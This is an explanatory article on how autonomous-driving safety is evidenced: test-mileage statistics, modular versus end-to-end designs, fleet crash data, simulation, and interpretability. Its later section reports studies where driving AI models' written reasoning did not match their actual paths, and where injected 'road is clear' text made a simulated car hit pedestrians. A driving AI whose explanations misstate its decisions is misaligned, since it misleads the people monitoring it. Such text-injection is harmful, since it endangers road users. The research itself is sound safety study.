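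One argument for this design is that the checker only has to judge the path the driver proposes, which is a narrower task than finding a good path among countless possibilities. For some tests the task is narrow enough for a proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars obeying the RSS rules for speed and distance along the road do not collide. The method also extends the proof from the mathematical model to the program compiled from it. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large driving network. The RSS proof does not cover steering, though, and it depends on RSS's assumptions about braking and correct perception.

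Traffic laws are harder to reduce to a formula. To decide whether a path obeys a police officer's hand signals, the checker has to interpret them, which is probably why Waymo uses AI in the layer at all. The effect of a fault in the learned test depends on how that test is combined with the conventional physical one. If a path must pass both, a fault in the learned test can block a good path or miss a breach of the law, but it cannot let through a path that fails the physical test. If the learned test can overrule the physical one, the whole layer is only as reliable as its network. Waymo has not published which arrangement it uses.

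Some wrong paths also break no physical limit. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane. The car has room to pass, and only the vision-language model, which is part of the learned driver, supplies the hint to turn around. Driving past the fire would still pass a collision test. A road closed for construction poses a similar problem, and several Waymo cars drove into one on a freeway in 2026. In such cases, the checker either needs much of the driver's ability to interpret the scene or has to accept the driver's choice of path.

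### False alarms and the fallback

A strict checker will also stop the car when nothing is wrong. If it tests ten paths a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it interferes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. If any one of three separate sensors can trigger the brakes, the probability of unnecessary braking triples, according to Driving Vision News' account of Shashua's presentation at CES 2025. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces the false alarms, but then the car will not brake for a pedestrian whom only the lidar has detected.

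Hard braking for a phantom pedestrian is dangerous on a busy road. Under RSS, the driver behind would usually be responsible for the collision, but the passengers could still be hurt. Too much caution is a problem even when it doesn't cause a crash. Mobileye notes that on a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest car would creep along in case a child ran out, and it would block traffic. Similarly, in Elluswamy's puddle example, a checker that never lets a car cross into the oncoming lane would reject the better path.

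The fallback in Nvidia's design may be weakest when it is needed. Carmakers adopted learned drivers because they expected them to handle strange situations better than classical software, but Huang's evaluator gives the car to the classical stack when the situation is strange enough to lower confidence. The rule-based PDM-Closed's lead over learned planners in unusual scenarios offers some reassurance. The fallback's job is also easier if it only has to bring the car to a safe stop. In a Level 2 car, the human driver can take over from there. A Level 4 car that stops in a motorway lane has no driver to move it, so its fallback has to be good enough to reach the shoulder.

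## Whether test miles can replace evidence about the parts

Supporters of a single network want to judge a car by how it drives. Anyone making a safety case that way has to state how much driving is enough. A few million miles are enough to assess the risk of minor crashes, but assessing the risk of deaths takes hundreds of millions, and in principle the count starts again whenever the software changes.

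### The number of miles

Let *R* be the average number of deaths per mile, and assume that every mile carries the same small risk. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Rn*). A developer whose cars have driven *n* miles without a death wants to claim that their death rate is below *R*. That is a fair conclusion if cars with a rate of *R* would have been unlikely to get so far. For a confidence level *C*, such as 95%, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*Rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives the number of failure-free miles:

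*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the cars must cover three times the average distance between deaths. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate in 2024, that is 250 million miles. The distance needed to show that a car is as safe as human drivers grows as human driving gets safer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimated a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, which raises the distance to 272 million miles.

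*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), contains the best-known version of this calculation. It used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover. That figure assumes no one dies during the test. If one person does, reaching the same confidence takes about 430 million miles at the 2025 rate.

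Developers usually want to claim that their cars are better than human drivers, which takes far more miles because they have to tell two similar rates apart. Rearranged, Kalra and Paddock's formula for this is

*n* = (1 − *A*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (*A*²*H*)

Here *H* is the human death rate and *A* is the improvement, so *A* = 0.2 means 20% fewer deaths. The *z* values, from the normal distribution, are 1.645 for 95% confidence and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With *A* = 0.2, the required distance is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance there would be about 124 deaths with human drivers and 99 with the better cars. A count of that size can easily vary by 10 by chance, so a gap of 25 is only just convincing. Showing an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

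Kalra and Paddock did the same sums for milder events, which happen more often and so need fewer miles:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
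| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish a car's safety before its release, at least for deaths and injuries.

All these figures are calculated as if nobody knew anything about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, a safety researcher objects that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, and prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

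Earlier evidence can make a large difference to what we should conclude from test miles. Suppose a new car is either sound, with a tenth of the human death rate, or has a hidden flaw that gives it three times the human rate. It then drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of a flaw falls to 4% if the two cases seemed equally likely at first, and to 0.2% if earlier evidence had already brought it down to 5%. Tests of the parts are one of the main sources of such evidence, so a developer who gives them up needs either a good replacement or many more miles.

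### Mobileye's proof that parts need less data

Mobileye's leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, tried to prove in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that dividing a system into parts can cut the data needed to validate it by many orders of magnitude.

The argument starts with an undivided system. Let ε be the highest acceptable probability of failure per example, meaning one input to the system. The tester has to distinguish a good system, which fails with probability ε or less, from a bad one, which fails with probability 2ε. On average the bad system fails once in 1/(2ε) examples. With far fewer examples than that, the tester will probably see no failures from either system and cannot tell them apart. The number of examples therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, as in the miles formula.

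Now suppose a dangerous failure happens only when several things go wrong together, as when the camera and the radar both miss another vehicle. The probabilities of independent failures multiply, as with Mobileye's separate sensor channels, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for some dependence with a factor *c*. They call a failure *z*₁ *c*-approximately independent of another failure *z*₂ if

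P(*z*₁ | *z*₂) ≤ *c* · P(*z*₁)

A radar failure makes a camera failure at most *c* times as likely as usual. If a dangerous event requires *T* failures at once, and the earlier failures make each further one at most *c* times as likely, the probability of the event is at most *c*^*T* times the product of the separate probabilities. For three components that each fail once in a million examples, with *c* = 1.1, the bound is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming that rate directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples, whereas confirming that each component fails only about once in a million takes roughly ten million.

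The arithmetic is correct, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not show how to measure *c*. In ten million examples, the radar would fail about ten times. If the camera worked all ten times, a tester could be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 26% of radar failures. Since the camera's usual failure rate is one in a million, *c* could still be as high as 260,000. To show that *c* is close to 1.1, the tester would have to collect cases in which both fail, and those should occur about once in a trillion examples, so the tester can avoid an enormous test only by assuming the value of *c*.

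Engineers have other reasons to expect a low *c*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but can fail around metal objects, which are unlikely to affect a camera. They expect fog to affect cameras and lidar differently, with cameras missing objects and lidar reporting objects that aren't there. Engineers could test these sensible physical arguments by seeking out fog and darkness. The arguments make a low *c* plausible, but they don't give the value needed for the multiplication.

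The proof also supports modules less than it first appears to, because it multiplies the failure probabilities of redundant systems, whereas perception, prediction, planning and control form a chain. A failure at any stage can cause a crash, so the probabilities add. For the complete system, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the failure probabilities of the sub-modules, double the total, and add a term for failures that occur although every sub-module worked. They assume that this term is close to zero and give a tyre exploding as an example of such a failure. But the road worker rolling out a carpet near Kendall's car may also have fallen outside what any module was designed to handle. To show that all such cases together are rare enough, a tester again needs on the order of 1/ε examples.

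They also assume that a detector is no worse at finding vehicles in dangerous positions than vehicles in general, because dangerous ones are usually close. This is often true, but their later example of a motorcyclist lying in the road counts against it, because the fall makes the person harder to recognise and also puts them in the car's path.

The same multiplication could apply to redundant end-to-end networks. Suppose one network drives on cameras alone, another drives on radar and lidar alone, and the car brakes if either produces a braking path. The car then hits a pedestrian only if both networks fail to brake, so the formula applies just as it does to two detectors, and neither network needs an object list.

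Modules make failures easier to count. Testers can run a new detector on old recordings and count its misses. A driving network's actions change what happens next, so a recording cannot show whether it would have crashed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues relied on this difference in 2017. They assumed that human driving causes one death per million hours and argued that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Their human rate is about three times what NHTSA's 2025 figure implies at 30 miles an hour. Demonstrating the thousandfold improvement on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Changing "a single line of code" in the planning software would then mean starting the test again.

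They treated planning and perception separately. A proof based on the RSS distance rule covers planning, so planning needs no test miles. For perception, they proposed three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each makes a given kind of mistake with probability *p* in an hour, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most 6*cp*². This is the 3ε² from Mobileye's three-system design, multiplied by *c* and then doubled because two subsystems can either miss a real danger together or report the same false one. As long as *c* is small, a *p* of about 10⁻⁵ is enough to reach the target of 10⁻⁹, and testers can check it with around 100,000 hours of recordings, a ten-thousandth of the data otherwise needed.

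### What Waymo's driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*. This is almost exactly the distance that the formula gives for the 2025 death rate. It does not show that Waymo matches human drivers on deaths, because the formula applies only to a record with no deaths and the national rate also includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare deaths alone and counts them together with serious injuries.

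| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators of automated cars must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash records and mileage data from the same areas, limited to passenger vehicles on the kinds of street its cars use. Drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The company publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. The reduction in injury crashes is greatest at junctions, where its cars had 15 against an expected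 404. It is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

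Differences this large can't be due to luck, but part of the reduction in injuries is due to driverless cars travelling empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involve a car with no passengers. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen as much as crashes with injuries.

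The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study that Swiss Re led with Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

All this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. But the comparison leaves out freeways, and one company's record does not show how safe another company's cars are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco and found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human benchmark, while Cruise's, then operated by GM's robotaxi company, crashed more often. Waymo's fleet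 also has modules, maps, hand-written rules and a validation layer, so its record cannot show that a single network would be safe without them.

Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles. It pools the data from all versions because dividing it would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but it does not establish that the newest version is safe. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company assesses this by applying twelve readiness criteria before each major change, and afterwards uses crash data to check its predictions. So the company with by far the most driverless miles does not treat them as a substitute for other evidence.

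For injuries, however, changing versions is a less serious problem with a fleet this size than the 2017 argument suggests. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so its cars covered nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. A week of that driving would produce about 15 injury crashes at the human rate and fewer than three at Waymo's average. If a new version running across the whole fleet were only as safe as a human driver, the crash reports would reveal it within a few weeks, though by then it would have injured people.

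### What Tesla's figures can and cannot show

Tesla has far more miles than Waymo. Its customers had driven over 8.2 billion with Full Self-Driving by early 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). But those drivers were supervising, so the figures measure how safely a person and the software drive together. If the drivers prevent 99 of every 100 crashes the software would otherwise cause, the software alone would cause 100 times as many crashes as the record shows. The crash totals don't show the real proportion, so they are weak evidence of how the same network would perform unsupervised in a Cybercab.

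The figures are disputed even as a measure of supervised driving. Tesla considers manual driving in its own cars the best comparison, because the same equipment records both. But drivers choose when to turn the system on, and may choose easier roads. Tesla separates highway driving from the rest, but Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that this is too crude, since some of the manual miles may be on much riskier rural highways. He adds that the drivers, vehicles and locations may also differ.

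Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised other objections in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, drawing on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla counts a crash in its own cars if an airbag deployed, but its US average uses crashes after which a vehicle was towed, including milder ones. Tesla counts its software as engaged only if it was active within five seconds of the crash, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Tesla defends the towing data as the closest match to its own category and accepts that its assumptions could push the US average up or down.

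Outsiders cannot resolve these disputes because Tesla does not publish auditable mileage. It has also redacted the description of what happened in 99.9% of its 3,763 crash reports, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*. In March 2026 a Tesla turning left in Batavia, Illinois, hit an oncoming pickup truck, and a passenger in the Tesla died. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, matched the police account to Tesla's federal report, which lists the driver-assistance system as engaged. Tesla had withheld the narrative, the software version and whether the road was in the system's approved area. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes similar redactions after two Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes, and says the Dutch regulator's file on the software is also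 sealed.

Tesla's robotaxis would provide more relevant evidence, but they have driven few miles. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean three or four crashes over the same distance. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But robotaxi operators have had to report contacts so slight that a private driver would ignore them, and NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 60% of property-damage crashes to the police. These reporting differences make the comparison unfair to Tesla, though it is also too generous because the early cars carried safety monitors who could intervene.

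### What simulation adds

Developers can also simulate the rare events that test cars hardly ever meet. Suppose that once every ten million miles another driver cuts across three lanes in front of the car, and that the car crashes in one of every 1,000 simulated versions of this. Such events would then cause one crash per ten billion miles. Adding up the same product for every kind of event gives an overall rate:

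crash rate = Σ (how often the event occurs per mile) × (probability of a crash when it does)

Road data supply the first factor, and simulation supplies the second. The method can in principle estimate rates that no fleet could measure directly. But it leaves out any event nobody thought to include, so it has the same gap that the leftover term represents in Mobileye's proof.

The simulation has to be closed-loop for this to work. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did in a replayed recording, the car behind may drive straight through it. Waymo, which has simulated tens of billions of miles, says closed-loop simulation lets it find some dangerous situations before its cars meet them on the road.

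Developers check a simulator's realism by comparing simulated driving with real driving. One simple check is to replay a recorded human drive in the simulator. The original driver did not crash, so if the simulated car does, the traffic around it is probably behaving unrealistically. This check favoured nuPlan-R's learned traffic. A more demanding check is to predict how often a new version of the driving software will crash, release it, and compare the prediction with what happens. Waymo describes such a process, but *Safe to Deploy* contains no predicted crash rates to compare with the actual ones.

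Both checks work best for common events. To confirm a simulated death rate of one per 100 million miles, a developer needs the same hundreds of millions of road miles that the simulation was meant to replace. Waymo has also studied deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but a learned driver may have kinds of fatal crashes that people rarely have, and old crash records would not include them.

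Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further and argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving system. Suppose a simulator predicts one version's crash rate perfectly, and the developers then train a new version. With a probability of one in 100 million, the new version does something strange that confuses nearby drivers and causes an accident. Nobody built the simulated drivers to respond to that behaviour, so the crash may never appear in the simulator. This is a good reason not to rely on simulation to prove an extremely low crash rate, but engineers can still use it to find faults, because they can examine each simulated crash and judge whether it could really happen.

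### Evidence that would settle the point

Better crash data would resolve much of the disagreement about injuries. The two senators want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage, road types and crash severity. Testing whether each release is safe would also require companies to break down the mileage by software version and stop redacting the version from crash reports.

The most direct test of the single-network view would be a driverless fleet that runs on such a network, without separate modules or a checker. On roads like Waymo's, the fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than the human benchmark. Showing that it was as good as Waymo's fleet would take about 4.5 million miles, and more if any injury crash occurred. A company like Tesla could drive those distances. The test would be more convincing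 if the developer also published a predicted injury rate before each release and several predictions in a row proved accurate. That would show that the developer could judge a new version without evidence about its parts.

Mobileye's argument depends on measuring how often separate channels fail together. A fleet can easily record each time the camera channel finds an object that the lidar channel misses. When both miss the same object, there is no disagreement to record, so engineers would need a third source, such as people labelling a sample of the recordings. This could establish *c* for common failures, but engineers would still have to argue that the same value holds for rare ones.

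No realistic amount of driving before a release can show that a system matches the national death rate. Even at Waymo's pace in early 2026, one version would have to run unchanged for about 16 months without a death.

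## Whether the network's inner workings can be inspected

Test driving cannot establish a new version's death rate before its release, so evidence from inside the network would be very valuable. In a modular pipeline, engineers get such evidence by reading the messages between the parts. Developers of end-to-end networks instead offer displays of detected objects, tools that analyse the network's internal numbers, explanations in plain English, and mathematical proofs. The main difficulty is that an explanation can describe the road accurately but be unrelated to why the car turned.

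### Displays of detected objects

Many end-to-end networks have auxiliary outputs, extra branches that draw boxes around pedestrians or mark the lanes. A decoder computes this display from the same encoder features that the planner uses to compute the path. If the display puts a pedestrian in the right place, the features must contain information about her, but the planner might not use it. Suppose the features consist of two numbers, and the decoder uses one while the planner uses the other. Then the display could be right every time while the car drives as if she weren't there.

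Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) used a Motional robotaxi in their tests for *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. On a private track, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it had planned to stop. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the learned planner didn't use the detection. It chose a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency procedure braked when the car got too close, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. A display of detected objects would only have strengthened the driver's false belief.

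A correct display is therefore evidence only that the sensors and encoder picked up the pedestrian. A wrong display is a reason to investigate, although the fault may lie in the decoder alone. Even if the planner ignored the displayed objects, a runtime checker can still test its paths against them, as in Waymo's and GM's designs.

### Probes and heat maps

Engineers can also look for information that the network wasn't trained to display. They run the network on many labelled scenes, record its features, and train a very simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those features, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross. If the probe predicts accurately on new scenes, the features contain that information. But a probe is in effect a display added after training, so it doesn't show that the planner uses the information either.

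A saliency map, or heat map, colours each pixel *x*ᵢ by the size of ∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ, which measures how strongly the path *p* responds to a small change in that pixel. Nvidia's engineers tested such a map on their steering network in 2017. When they shifted only the highlighted parts of the image sideways, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting the rest had much less effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted parts mattered in those images, but it does not show what the network represented them as.

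Research has concentrated on saliency maps. A table of explanation methods in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists eight studies of these maps for end-to-end driving, one study that explains a network's internal structure after training, and none that translates a whole network into a more interpretable model.

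In models that process text and images together, researchers can also measure attention, the weight the model gives each piece of input as it produces its output. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a driving model that writes its reasoning before its path. In the last layer, 11.5% of the model's attention went to the images while it wrote the reasoning, but only 1.8% while it wrote the path. Another 27% went to text giving the car's own motion and route. Attention is only a correlation, so to establish what caused the path, researchers have to change something and see whether the path changes.

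### Concepts that the planner has to use

Kenny and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by making the planner depend on the explanation. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, sits in the middle of an existing learned planner. It turns the planner's features into scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use those scores to choose a path. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions. Motional suggests showing the concepts on a dashboard in real time.

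The explanations helped both the safety driver on the track and participants in a larger online study, based on real driving in Las Vegas, predict what the car would do. Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful", and the design gives some support for this because the concept scores feed into the path.

It is less certain what the scores mean. Kenny and colleagues measured a precision of 23%, so only about one in four of the concepts CW-Net reports match the labels. A score called "close to cyclist" may therefore affect the path but represent something other than closeness to a cyclist. CW-Net also explains a planner that receives lists of objects, so it does not show how a network recognizes a cyclist from pixels. In a safety case, it can support claims about how the planner works, but not about perception.

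### LINGO and Alpamayo

Wayve took a different approach in 2023 with LINGO-1, which comments on the driving in ordinary language. Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking* describes how the company recorded expert drivers on UK roads explaining their actions aloud, such as slowing down because a car was merging into their lane. Wayve then combined its driving software with a large language model. LINGO-1 learned what an expert would say in a given scene, so its commentary need not match the calculation that steers the car. Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, produces the commentary and the driving in a single model, which makes a connection between them possible but does not guarantee one.

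Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Nvidia tries to make the explanations from its Alpamayo models faithful by using them to compute the car's path. A vision-language model receives the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a sentence, such as Nvidia's example "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". A second network then refines random noise into a path in about ten steps, using the images, the motion and the sentence. Because this network also receives the images, it can still produce a path that doesn't depend on the sentence.

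The training sentences are themselves reconstructions, written without asking the drivers for their reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how annotators watched the two seconds before a driving decision and marked what might have caused it. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence linking the two. Models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the data by a similar method. Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the reasoning and the path, and reported that consistency improved by 37%.

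### What happens when researchers change the reasoning

Song and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 50,000 driving samples, leaving out different information each time. They scored the planned paths out of 100 over three seconds of recorded driving.

| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, text about the car's motion and route, and written reasoning | 92.6 |
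| The same without reasoning | 92.6 |
| The text alone, without images or reasoning | 92.9 |
| Images and reasoning, without the text | 54.6 |
| Everything, but with the decision in the reasoning swapped for an incompatible one | 92.4 |

The model planned just as well without its cameras as with them, which is another case of causal confusion. The researchers then reversed the sideways part of the car's past motion in the text. In every sample they inspected, the model's reasoning correctly supported one direction while its path turned the other way. These results are partly due to the test itself, since continuing as before is often good enough for three seconds. They still show that a model can reason sensibly and score well without the two being connected.

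The strongest evidence for faithfulness comes from Uber. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road in a simulator and replaced its reasoning with sentences they had written. When the sentence described a pedestrian ahead, the distance the model planned to travel over the next two seconds fell by 0.35 metres. An instruction to accelerate increased it by 0.08 metres. The changes added up, and after 5.9 seconds of driving with the pedestrian sentence, the car was 15 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. As a control, the researchers removed the model's own reasoning and reinserted it using the same procedure, which left the planned path unchanged.

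They then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted the message that the road was clear. The car had stopped every time without the message. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it never hit a stopped car that blocked the lane. The reasoning therefore influenced the driving, and this was dangerous when the reasoning was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the effects are probably upper bounds, because Alpamayo had not trained on images from this simulator and may have relied on the text more than usual.

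The result was very different for ORION, a research model whose reasoning and driving agreed more often than Alpamayo's. A sample of ORION's reasoning that made the car brake shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order did so in 81.4%, and the word "depicts", repeated, did so in 90.4%. ORION's path depended on the text but not on its meaning. A monitor that only compares the path with the reasoning, as *Drive the Thoughts* proposes, could therefore approve ORION's driving without revealing why it drove that way.

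In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 real driving events in the format it was built for. They rewrote the decision in the model's reasoning, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. The remaining shift averaged 0.64 metres, about 19% of the 3.28-metre shift when they blanked the cameras. This was the largest effect of any change they made to the model's text.

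This conflicts less with Uber's result than it seems to, because both teams found that the meaning of the text moves Alpamayo 1.5's path, and a good driver should depend more on its cameras than on one sentence. KAIST's other finding is more concerning. In 155 scenes where the reasoning announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on the announced side only 71 times, no better than chance. Some mismatches may come from bends in the road, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. But AutoVLA, another driving model, went the way it had announced in 187 of 202 scenes on a different dataset.

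AutoVLA's agreement does not make it more faithful. On the events that both models drove, deleting its reasoning moved the path by 0.67 metres, while rewriting the decision moved it by only 0.26 metres. Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that the models had named as reasons. The models consistently left these objects out of their new reasoning, but the new path did not always match that reasoning.

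Alpamayo 1.5 drives about as well without its reasoning as with it. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, tested it in 300 simulated scenes. The car passed 252 with the reasoning and 243 when they hid the reasoning from the network that produces the path, a gap small enough to be chance. It passed 262 when they trained a controller to adjust the reasoning's influence at each step, which suggests that the reasoning helps in some scenes and misleads in others.

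In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The models' scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their paths. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, while the general model closest to the one it was built on scored 71%. Part of that gap may be due to formatting, because answers the scoring program could not read counted as wrong. In one scene, the researchers also gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasoning, and its path did not change.

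For a safety case, a written explanation from Alpamayo 1.5 is a useful lead for an engineer but weak evidence of why the car did something. Nvidia does not rely on the explanation alone, since its design also has an arbitration layer. The experiments also suggest that making explanations more faithful has a drawback, because a mistaken sentence can do more harm when the text has more control over the path.

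### Formal verification

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification proves that a network *N* has a stated property for every input *x* in a stated set *X*, namely that the output *N*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*.

Suppose a tiny network decides how hard to brake for a stationary obstacle. Its inputs are the speed *s*, in tens of metres per second, and the gap *g*, in tens of metres. It has two neurons, and *y* is the braking:

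*h*₁ = max(0, 2*s* − *g*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *s* − *g*)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Engineers want to prove that *y* is at least 0.5 at every speed from 15 to 20 m/s and every gap from 10 to 20 metres, so *s* lies between 1.5 and 2 and *g* between 1 and 2. The quickest method is to work out the range of each neuron. *h*₁ lies between 1 and 3, and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that *y* is at least 1 − 1 = 0. The bound falls short of 0.5 because it combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂, which never occur together.

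The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *s* is no greater than *g*, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* equals *h*₁, which is at least 1. If *s* is greater than *g*, then *y* = (2*s* − *g*) − (*s* − *g*) = *s*, which is at least 1.5. The property holds in both cases, and so for infinitely many combinations of speed and gap, which no number of tests could establish.

Each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. In 2017 researchers proved properties of this kind for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks each have 300 such neurons. Each network could therefore have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. Verification tools avoid most of them by calculating tighter ranges.

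An annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, has included much larger networks. One of the largest, in 2022 and 2023, was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion, more than 70 times as many, and it also writes text and refines its path over several steps. Nvidia's 2016 steering network has 250,000 parameters, so its size would not stop the tools from checking it.

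The other obstacle is deciding what to prove, and faster tools would not remove it. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so "an aircraft is close and straight ahead" can be written as a range for each number. A colour image with a million pixels consists of three million numbers, and no one has a formula for which combinations show a pedestrian, because such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

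Researchers usually prove something narrower. They take one photograph *x*⁰ and let every pixel value vary by up to a small amount ε, so that *X* contains all images with |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every *i*. They then prove that the output stays nearly the same for every image in *X*. The set is enormous, but its images are almost identical pictures of the same pedestrian in the same place. The proof doesn't cover her standing a metre to the left or opening an umbrella. Engineers could instead use a second network to define what counts as a pedestrian, but the proof would then be only as good as that definition.

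Formal verification is most useful for components whose inputs have a defined meaning, such as a runtime checker or a planner that receives object lists. This gives developers a reason to keep at least one human-readable interface.

### What would make an explanation count as proof

ORION shows that agreement between the explanation and the driving is not enough. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) likewise calls it necessary but not sufficient, and looks for errors at every step from observation to action.

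Suppose a developer claims that its car brakes for pedestrians because the network has detected them. The developer would first have to show that the internal signal for "pedestrian" is present when a pedestrian is there and absent otherwise. Next, engineers would delete the signal without changing the image and check that the car no longer brakes. They would also insert the signal on an empty road and check that the car brakes, with a control like Uber's to rule out side effects of the procedure. Finally, they would hold the signal fixed and vary everything else that might explain the braking, such as the brake lights of the car ahead.

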